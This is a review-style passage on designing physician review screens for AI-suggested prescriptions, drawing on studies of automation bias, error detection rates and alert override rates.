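A physician who sees the AI's suggestion first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. The screen can instead prompt her to enter her own decision before it shows the suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design with 199 members of the public, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. One group chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced reliance most. People who like effortful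 thinking benefited more.

Choosing food online is very different from prescribing, but two studies have used the same order with doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer exam-style questions alone, then see a language model's answers with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated intensive care unit chose doses before they saw the AI's, then changed 46% of their prescriptions.

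Both results show that doctors who record their own answer first can still be swayed by advice, including bad advice. Neither result shows that deciding first helps, because every doctor did it.

The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. A physician who works out the whole prescription herself saves little time by having software propose it, and if the step appears too often, she will click any answer to get past it. The heading also reveals part of the answer, since a screen about anticoagulants implies that the patient might need one. Deciding first is therefore best reserved for new prescriptions of drugs that can cause serious harm. The decision can be a simple choice among "full dose," "reduced dose," "do not start" and "cannot tell yet."

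### Patient data

The reviewer needs to see the facts most likely to show that the suggestion is wrong, with the date of each. For lithium, these include the last blood level, kidney function and any drug that raises the level. These facts can be hard to find in a long general summary.

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* describes a useful model, an alert for patients with sudden kidney injury. The alert displayed the patient's level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and its trend, named the drugs of concern, and linked directly to the orders. The trend helps because a creatinine of 1.4 means something different in a patient who had 0.8 last week than in one who has had 1.4 for years.

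Facts about the individual patient can also change prescribing. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt* covers four randomized trials in which clinicians ordering antibiotics learned when a patient's risk of infection with drug-resistant bacteria was below 10%. They prescribed fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics. A risk estimate like this is persuasive even when it is wrong, so the designer should test it on local patients before displaying it.

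The values should come straight from the record rather than from the prescribing model's summary, which will probably omit anything the model missed. The screen should also list missing values. "No weight recorded in the past year" is safer than a blank space, which is easy to overlook.

### Explanations, citations and confidence ratings

In early trials, explanations did little to help clinicians spot an AI's faulty reasoning. In one trial, run from April 2022 to January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed fictional patients who had acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and the same predictions with image-based explanations lowered it by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

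Explaining a suggested dose also made little difference to what doctors prescribed. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. Compared with doctors who had no advice, those who saw the AI's dose changed the fluid rate by an average of 90 milliliters an hour, and those who also saw which patient features had influenced the AI changed it by 85. How useful doctors found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the AI, so asking doctors which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

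Those experiments used older systems that could not give explanations in sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, now also an old model, with 101 US radiologists. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing only a diagnosis, or a ranked list of five, did not clearly improve accuracy. Radiologists followed the list's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong, compared with about 30% when a wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning.

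That result favors written reasoning, but part of the gain came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In the cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In some of Chanda's cases, the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they judged that no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgments, rather than random assignment, determined the groups. The danger is plausible in prescribing, because an accurately cited guideline can recommend a dose that is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. A citation should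 open the exact passage and show beside it the patient's values for any conditions the passage sets.

Warnings about doubtful advice look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average from three different language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher.

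Since the group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial can't separate their effects. A green light could also do harm, because models that lack the same test result can all suggest the same wrong dose. A cautious design would therefore show amber or red when the rating is low and nothing when it is high.

### One suggestion or several

Offering physicians several options may work less well, even though it seems to leave them more freedom. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's advice for these cases was often poor. Physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of treatments to avoid. A panel of five experts had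 rated every possible choice in advance.

| What the physician saw | Decisions that the experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

Showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid, though no format differed significantly from giving no advice. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal decision only 31.8% of the time. Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, such as slightly less fluid, but some accepted poor advice unchanged. Several who saw multiple options complained that the options contradicted one another.

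However, Medical Economics' *‘Choice overload’ may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025) reports an experiment in which 402 US primary care physicians were more likely to choose higher-quality care when a prompt offered two or more alternatives. Those alternatives were all evidence-based, whereas Sivaraman's model could offer several bad ones. A sensible compromise is to show one AI suggestion with an editable dose and take any alternatives from a guideline. Changing a dose should take hardly more effort than approving it, because Sivaraman's physicians corrected much of the bad advice by adjusting it.

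### The approve button

Preselecting "approve" saves a click on every correct suggestion. It also means that a physician who presses Enter without reading has issued a prescription.

Preselected values can be useful when they steer prescribers toward the safer choice. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes record systems that prefilled opioid quantities for three, five or seven days, so that a hurried prescriber would stay within the state's limits. On a review screen, the preselected choice would be whatever the software proposed, even if it was unsafe. The screen should therefore start with nothing selected, and the Enter key should not approve anything. It should also have no "approve all" button, because that would let a physician approve suggestions for patients whose records they never opened.

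Physicians already face a similar task when they sign refills that staff have prepared. *Rationale and design of the Novel Uses of adaptive Designs*, a trial protocol for reducing risky prescriptions, includes an alert that appears at signing. An alert at that point can interrupt a physician who is signing from habit, but probably only if it appears rarely.

Some hospitals make confirmation harder. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a Japanese hospital where physicians had to enter a password to override certain alerts. A password establishes which physician approved the order and slows her down, but she can type it without reading anything.

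### Required reasons and workarounds

If a physician has to type a reason to reject a suggestion but can approve it with one click, a tired physician has an incentive to approve. Many designers would set up the screen this way because the developer wants to know what the software got wrong.

Requiring text for both actions removes the imbalance but invites meaningless entries. A physician can type a period, "ok" or "n/a" and continue. TechTarget's account of the Powers review includes several other workarounds:

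- Clinicians avoided a note template because it made them state the purpose of chemotherapy, and documentation did not improve.
- Researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered a hard stop.
- Many clinicians took the fastest route through a mandatory pain assessment, even when it left contradictory information in the record.

The block in the warfarin trial had a similar weakness, since a clinician could enter Pneumocystis prevention as the reason even when it was not. These workarounds are more dangerous than dismissed warnings because later clinicians may rely on the false entries.

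A short list works better than a text box. To reject a suggestion, the physician should only have to tap "wrong drug," "wrong dose," "information missing" or "not needed," with the option to add a comment. To approve a high-risk drug, she should choose the condition it treats from a list with nothing preselected. The system can compare her choice with the software's coded reason and hold the order if they differ. She can still guess, but this check would catch a wrong guess.

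Testing and frequency also matter. In the Powers review, teams whose hard stops users accepted tended to credit repeated testing with clinicians and quick fixes after complaints. One team thought users probably accepted its hard stops because the stops rarely appeared.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is worthwhile when the first wants to exceed a hard dose limit or lacks the expertise to judge a dangerous drug. A pharmacist is often the better choice for questions about dose and interactions, and a specialist for whether the patient needs the drug.

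The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently she judges the suggestion. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong suggestions. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the pair will still miss 30%, and the patient will have waited longer. The first reviewer may also take less care because she expects someone else to catch her mistakes. To keep the second review independent, the screen should show the patient data and the suggestion but hide the first decision until the second reviewer has recorded her own.

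Double review of every new drug would also roughly double the workload. When two reviewers disagree, the system needs a named person to settle it, or the suggestion will sit in the queue.

### When nobody reviews in time

A suggestion must never become a prescription because a deadline has passed, since that would remove the safeguard when reviewers are busiest. Discarding an overdue suggestion without notice is also dangerous, as the patients who waited for warfarin show.

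The review deadline should depend on how much harm a delay could cause. A patient with a new clot in the lung needs treatment within hours and should skip the queue and go straight to a clinician. For a renewal, the review period can start while the patient still has ten days of tablets. If the first physician has not responded halfway through that period, the system should alert a named backup. If the period ends without a response, a staff member should contact the patient, and a clinician should arrange a short supply or another appointment if stopping the drug would be unsafe.

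The software should recalculate an expired suggestion, since the patient's test results or medicines may have changed. The system must also notify the clinic that the suggestion has expired. Otherwise the physician may assume that the pharmacy has the prescription when it does not.

### A screen for a first-time anticoagulant

Suppose a 78-year-old man has newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The software proposes apixaban at 5 milligrams twice a day to lower his risk of stroke. He weighs 71 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.3. He also takes clopidogrel because he received a heart stent 14 months ago, and taking it with apixaban makes bleeding more likely.

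The review has two steps. The physician first sees his data and records her own decision:

| Field or button | Content and behavior |
|---|---|
| Patient | Name, date of birth, age, allergies |
| Reason for review | "No anticoagulant dispensed in the past 365 days" or "history unknown" |
| Deadline | Time remaining and the name of the backup physician |
| Diagnosis | Atrial fibrillation, with the date, the heart tracing and the name of the clinician who confirmed it |
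| Stroke risk | Age, sex, earlier stroke, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, artery disease |
| Bleeding risk | Earlier bleeds, blood count and platelets, liver disease, alcohol use, all with dates |
| Dose data | Weight, latest creatinine and its trend, with dates |
| Current medicines | Full list, including over-the-counter painkillers, with clopidogrel highlighted |
| Missing information | Every required item that the system could not find |
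| My decision | "Full dose," "reduced dose," "do not start" or "cannot tell yet," with none preselected |
| **Show suggestion** | Stays inactive until the physician has recorded a decision |
| **Open full record** | Opens the record without closing the review |

The second step adds the AI suggestion below the same data:

| Field or button | Content and behavior |
|---|---|
| Suggested prescription | Drug, dose, times per day, quantity and length of treatment, all editable |
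| Comparison | Any difference between the physician's decision and the suggestion |
| Label check | The US label's criteria for the reduced dose: any two of age 80 or over, weight 60 kilograms or less, creatinine 1.5 or more |
| Explanation | Up to three sentences, each linked to a value in the record or a passage in the label |
| Doubt warning | Amber or red for a low rating, nothing for a high one |
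| Condition treated | The physician chooses from a list with nothing preselected |
| Plan for clopidogrel | "Continue," "stop" or "ask cardiologist" |
| **Approve** | Issues the prescription as written |
| **Change and approve** | Issues the edited prescription and keeps the original suggestion |
| **Reject** | Opens the four short reasons and an optional comment |
| **Request information** | Sends a question or test order to a named person and keeps the deadline running |
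| **Ask a pharmacist** | Starts a call or message and attaches the case |
| **Pass to another physician** | Requires a named recipient, who must accept |
| **Write my own order** | Closes the suggestion and opens ordinary ordering, with its usual safety checks |

Both approval buttons stay inactive if the weight is missing, the creatinine is more than 30 days old, or the physician has not chosen a condition and a plan for clopidogrel. An on-call pharmacist can release the order when waiting for a test would be more dangerous than starting treatment. The 30-day limit is a starting value, and a clinic should shorten it for patients whose kidney function is changing.

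The system needs to keep the original suggestion because the health record may otherwise store only the final order. This happened in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for apixaban and similar drugs. Prescribers changed their order after 83 of 243 alerts, but the record system kept only the final version, so the researchers had to redesign the system to capture the order that had triggered the alert.

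In this example, the man meets none of the label's criteria for a reduced dose, so 5 milligrams is correct. The clopidogrel decision is harder. If the physician chooses "ask cardiologist," the approval buttons stay inactive until the cardiologist answers or the physician selects an interim plan. The deadline still applies during this time.

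## How often physicians notice a wrong suggestion

Even a good screen protects the patient only if the physician notices when a suggestion is wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the physician rejects or corrects. Most estimates come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians bad advice, and these estimates range from about 10% to more than 80%. Much of the variation seems to depend on how obvious the error was.

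### Wrong advice about drugs and doses

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, tested 26 general practitioners (GPs) from Britain's National Health Service on 20 fictional patients each. For each patient, the GP chose a prescription, saw the software's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was right for 70% of the patients and wrong for 30%. Of the 520 prescriptions, 50.4% were right before the advice and 58.3% after it. The GPs corrected a wrong prescription in 13.1% of cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Goddard and two colleagues also published the experiment as a journal article in 2014.

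That 5.2% understates the danger of wrong advice, because only about 156 of the 520 decisions came with wrong advice. If the GPs started with the right answer in half of those, as they did overall, they abandoned roughly 27 of 79 right answers, or about a third. They would then have ended with the right prescription in only a third of the wrong-advice cases. In half of the 156 they would have been wrong from the start, and closer attention would not have helped a GP who did not know the right drug.

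In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed 78% of dangerous drugs when the software gave no warning. When it falsely warned about a safe drug, they withheld the drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without the software. A drug handbook available on the screen throughout would have exposed both kinds of error. Correct warnings helped a great deal, but students still missed the error in 8% of cases where the software correctly warned them. Some explained that the patient already took the drug regularly, and a physician might approve a harmful renewal for the same reason.

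Physicians caught far more errors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). Festor, Nagendran and colleagues sent 38 intensive care physicians on a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, paper charts and an experimenter who played the nurse. The researchers wrote the AI's doses and made them dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. Each physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's doses, and then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. This is close to the decision a physician makes at a review gate.

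The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts cases in which a physician asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would have caught the error. The 83% figure probably overestimates how many unsafe doses physicians would stop in ordinary prescribing, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians were not short of time and had already settled on their own dose. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses. If 5 of every 100 suggestions were unsafe, physicians stopping doses at the same rates would stop about 4 unsafe suggestions and 28 safe ones.

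Half of the physicians also wore working eye-tracking glasses. They looked more at the AI's screen when its dose was unsafe, but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. Apparently they recognized these errors because the number looked wrong, not by rechecking the patient's data. A dose that looks normal but is wrong for a particular patient would not give them that cue.

Antidepressants are a harder test, since several drugs may be reasonable for the same patient. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 descriptions of patients with depression. Twelve came with a recommendation, and four of those recommendations were for a drug that a panel of five experts had rated a poor choice. The researchers used the panel's ratings to score each decision from 0 (worst)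 to 1 (best).

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 with no advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Bad advice clearly made their choices worse, but the gain from good advice could be due to chance. A clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667. The low score without advice raises some doubt about the standard, because the five experts may have had different preferences from working psychiatrists. Clinicians were about as confident after bad advice as without any (3.62 and 3.67 on a five-point scale), so a reviewer who feels sure of her decision may still have missed the error.

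In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase was not clearly different for good and poor recommendations, which suggests automation bias. But other physicians corrected poor recommendations by adjusting them, so the detection rate has to count modifications as well as rejections.

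Seeing how patients fare may not correct a physician's trust in the AI either. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which an AI wrongly labeled fictional patients as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug, and recommended more doses for those it labeled highly sensitive. In one experiment the drug worked moderately well for everyone, and in another it did not work at all. The physicians saw the results patient by patient, yet they generally continued to trust the labels, and in the second experiment they failed to realize that the drug did not work.

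### Wrong advice from language models

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, which might make their errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this plausible but identifies no study that tested it directly. But several trials have measured what physicians do when a language model is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which physicians deferred to ChatGPT's mistakes despite a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians, all from Pakistan, had 75 minutes to assess six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's advice or ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which advice a physician had received scored the physician's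 possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with planted errors. These figures cover all six cases, including three in which neither group saw an error, so the effect of the errors appears smaller than it was. If both groups did equally well on those three, physicians given planted errors got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases that contained one.

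Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger than the overall result. Under mandatory review, physicians cannot skip the suggestion. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

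An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* is more reassuring about experienced doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, to diagnose skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to defer to it, which directly supports a screen that makes them decide first.

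An earlier survey seems to contradict this. *Attitudes towards trusting artificial intelligence insights* asked 50 GPs to assess skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. *Confidence in AI in general practice* reports that only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with the tool when its diagnosis was wrong. The two studies use different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. A GP who would have misdiagnosed the lesion anyway counts as a failure in the survey but does not lower the average accuracy in Xu's study. The survey's measure is more useful for a review gate, since the patient gets the wrong treatment whether or not the GP would have made the mistake without the tool.

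Physicians have also done well at catching errors that researchers did not plant. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses, not counting any they failed to notice. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The cardiologists usually identified these errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

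The task most like a review gate was replying to patient messages, because each physician started from a finished draft and any error in it went through if they sent it unchanged. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with them adequately, a detection rate of 25% to 35%.

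### From diagnosis to prescribing

The trials by Qazi and Xu and the GP survey all concern diagnosis. They are good evidence that doctors can follow bad advice that is fluently written, but their percentages do not apply directly to prescribing.

Some prescribing errors are easier to check for than a wrong diagnosis, because a physician can compare a dose with the label, or a drug with the patient's allergies, in a few seconds. Other prescribing decisions have no single right answer. In Sivaraman's experiment, physicians without AI chose, among them, an average of nearly eight different treatments for the same case, and it is hard for a reviewer to call a suggestion wrong when her colleagues disagree that much.

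Physicians reviewing a prescription can also miss diagnostic errors. If the software mistakes a patient's bipolar depression for ordinary depression and suggests sertraline, the drug, the dose and the label all fit the recorded diagnosis, so a physician who checks only the prescription will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have to question the diagnosis, which the physicians in Qazi's study did badly.

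### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Two more experiments help show which errors people catch. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of dispensed pills with a reference picture of the right drug. They did 100 comparisons alone and 100 with an AI's advice, and half of the pharmacists also saw how certain the AI was. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a fictional AI.

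| Error | Reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme dose in intensive care (Festor and colleagues) | 38 physicians | 83% |
| Wrong pills that the AI had approved (Lester) | 30 pharmacists | 77% with a plain verdict, 83% with the AI's certainty shown |
| Wrong mammogram rating (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Error in a drafted reply to a patient (epocrates) | 20 physicians | 25% to 35%, depending on the error |
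| Dangerous drug without a warning (Lyell and colleagues) | 120 medical students | 22% |
| Wrong skin diagnosis (*Confidence in AI in general practice*) | 50 GPs | 10% of the GPs |

The tasks and measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but the pattern makes sense. An extreme dose is easy to notice, and Lester's pharmacists had both pictures in front of them. The students had to look up each drug and compare it with the patient's history. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, points out that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify.

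Missing information is especially hard to notice because the reader has to realize that something should be there. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled speech often produces visible nonsense, but omissions were harder to find. A lithium suggestion that ignores a new blood pressure drug is similarly hard to catch, since the prescription itself looks complete.

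A builder without local measurements could reasonably plan on physicians catching about 80% of gross dosing errors but fewer than half of errors that look like ordinary prescriptions. Both figures are rough judgments based on small experiments.

### Experience and trust

Experience helps physicians notice wrong suggestions, but not enough to rely on. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Goddard's results were less clear. Although less experienced GPs changed their answers more often after seeing the advice, wrong advice did not mislead them significantly more often.

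Junior physicians can compensate for inexperience by asking for help. In Festor's simulation, physicians with under five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe doses and more senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. Juniors may also be easier to persuade. After one unsafe dose, the experimenter playing the nurse tried up to three times to change each physician's mind. Only two physicians gave in, both of them junior. A clinic that uses junior reviewers therefore needs a senior colleague who answers quickly.

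Goddard found that GPs' trust in the particular program and their confidence in their own answer both influenced whether they changed that answer. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI's first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it. Physicians may come to trust a real system in the same way after months of good suggestions.

Distrusting the software is different from noticing its errors, because a distrustful physician may reject good suggestions too. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it, but greater familiarity was associated with less accurate choices. Medical Economics reports that experts are especially prone to override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that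 adding a human check lowered performance where AI alone did better than people.

### Time pressure and workload

Hurried physicians probably miss more errors, but the prescribing experiments have not shown it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Goddard planned to test time pressure but dropped it because too few GPs took part.

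Lyell and colleagues tested whether interruptions and complexity affect automation bias. In some cases they interrupted students with a dose calculation, and in others they gave them 17 pieces of information instead of 6. Neither change had an effect. But the students could return to a half-finished order on the screen, and nobody was waiting for them. Even in the simple cases, students working without software missed nearly half of the errors, so those cases may have been too hard to reveal any effect of added complexity.

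Fatigue from many decisions in a row could have a similar effect. *Assessing decision fatigue in general practitioners prescribing decisions* (Maier, 2024) studied Australian GPs' prescribing over the working day and concluded that reducing decision fatigue might bring prescribing closer to guidelines. The GPs were writing their own prescriptions, so the study is only indirect evidence about reviewers. It is still a good reason to log the time of each review and its place in the reviewer's queue.

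### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that "nothing there" was nearly always right and stopped searching sooner.

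Searching an image for a few seconds is different from reviewing a prescription, but research on automation suggests a similar problem. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate software increases automation bias, so people become less able to catch its remaining failures.

More accurate software is still safer overall. If Wolfe's rates applied to 1,000 suggestions, reviewers would miss 16 of 100 errors when 10% of the suggestions were wrong, and 3 of 10 when 1% were wrong. Fewer errors would reach patients with the more accurate software, but each error would be almost twice as likely to get past the reviewer. A high detection rate in a pilot with error-prone software may therefore fall once the software improves.

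Lester's experiment shows the difficulty of measuring how often reviewers notice an AI's mistakes. The pharmacists' AI was right 98.5% of the time, so the researchers lowered its accuracy to 79% to produce enough mistakes. Even then, each pharmacist saw only two wrong bottles that the AI had approved. Fifteen pharmacists used each version of the AI, so the catch rates of 77% and 83% differ by only two bottles, 23 versus 25 out of 30. The pharmacists also encountered many other errors during the experiment, which may have kept them alert.

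### Training, warnings and accountability

Training alone does not solve the problem. Qazi's physicians had taken a course on the limits of language models and how to evaluate their output. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without the course. Lyell and colleagues report little success from several related remedies, including teaching people about automation bias, letting them experience the software's failures and prompting them to verify its advice.

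Evidence is stronger for warnings tied to a particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that a benchmark figure and traffic lights helped physicians who already had AI training. The gain was 7.6 points, but the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the real benefit could be small. The trial also tested diagnosis rather than prescribing.

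Showing the AI's uncertainty had mixed effects on the pharmacists in Lester's study. When the AI advised rejecting the right pills, pharmacists who saw its certainty resisted the advice 86% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw only a plain verdict. But when the AI approved the right pills, pharmacists who saw its certainty accepted 94% of them, compared with 99% for those who saw only the verdict. In mandatory review, unnecessary rejections like these would delay treatment.

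The evidence on accountability is thin and comes mostly from outside medicine. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Lyell and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as an example of a remedy with limited success. One physician in Sivaraman's experiment wrote that the AI made her spend more time on the patient because it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." This is only one comment, but it suggests that physicians might review more carefully if they expected a colleague to check some of their approvals.

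Formal responsibility alone is probably not enough to make physicians catch wrong suggestions. Clinicians are already responsible for their patients, yet *Black Box Warning* describes an electrocardiogram study in which they accepted about a quarter of the computer's wrong readings.

### Do fictional patients exaggerate the problem?

These experiments may make physicians look more careless than they are. Participants know that nobody will be hurt, and they may be taking part for a gift card. They can't phone the patient, order another test or draw on years of knowing her. Festor's simulation, one of the most realistic, also had one of the highest detection rates. The electrocardiogram study supports this possibility to some extent, because clinicians treating real patients rejected about three-quarters of the wrong readings, a higher share than in most of the laboratory experiments.

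Real patients in the electrocardiogram study received drugs they did not need, so the problem also occurs in practice. Experiments make wrong suggestions easier to notice in some ways. Physicians had more than 12 minutes per patient in Qazi's study and about 7 in Festor's. Participants who know that researchers are studying how they use AI may also expect it to be wrong.

Errors were also far more common in these studies than they should be in routine use. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the misled physicians in Qazi's study, in a third for Festor's and Jacobs's participants, and in about a fifth for Lester's and Biro's. If 1% of suggestions were wrong and a physician reviewed 50 a day, she would see a wrong one about every other day, after approving roughly a hundred good ones.

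## How too many warnings lead clinicians to dismiss them

A physician who approves about a hundred good suggestions for every bad one is in much the same position as a clinician whose ordering software keeps warning her about harmless prescriptions. Researchers have studied such warnings for more than 20 years, mostly by counting how often clinicians override them.

### How often clinicians override warnings

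Clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug warnings, a widely quoted range from a 2006 review that van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. She began the research after physicians at her Dutch hospital admitted that they often dismissed warnings without reading them. The range covers very different kinds of warnings. At one hospital, clinicians overrode 27% of the most serious overdose warnings but 93% of the less serious interaction warnings. At another, they overrode about half of allergy warnings at first and about three-quarters five years later.

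Newer figures are no better. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, cite a meta-analysis that put clinicians' uptake of all kinds of decision support at 34.2%. Their review of 67 papers suggests that time alone does not solve the problem, since clinicians were still working around the software's limitations five years after a hospital introduced it.

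### When overriding is the right decision

A high override rate can mean poor warnings, inattentive clinicians or both. Suppose clinicians at each of two clinics override 90 of 100 warnings. At the first clinic, 85 of the 90 concern harmless combinations, so the warnings are poor and the clinicians are mostly right to override them. At the second, clinicians miss real dangers in 40 of the 90, although the 50 useless warnings may have led them to stop reading.

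Experts can review patient charts to distinguish appropriate overrides of warnings from inappropriate ones. In a study of six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, researchers wrote criteria for each type of warning, such as whether the patient had already tolerated the drug. Two pharmacists then independently judged 2,448 overrides against those criteria. They discussed their disagreements, and a physician settled any that remained. The pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

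Reviews in other settings found that a smaller share of overrides were appropriate. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied three years of warnings at a 793-bed teaching hospital and judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. An earlier review of 600 outpatient overrides found that 53% were appropriate.

| | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
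|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings overridden | 52.6% | 73.3% | 88.5% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 53% | About 60% | 81.6% |
| Appropriate overrides of allergy warnings | 92% | 96.5% | 69% to 89% |
| Appropriate overrides of kidney warnings | 12% | 2.2% | Most |

The intensive care units had both the highest override rate and the highest share of justified overrides, so a hospital that judged clinicians by override rate alone would have blamed those whose overrides were most often justified.

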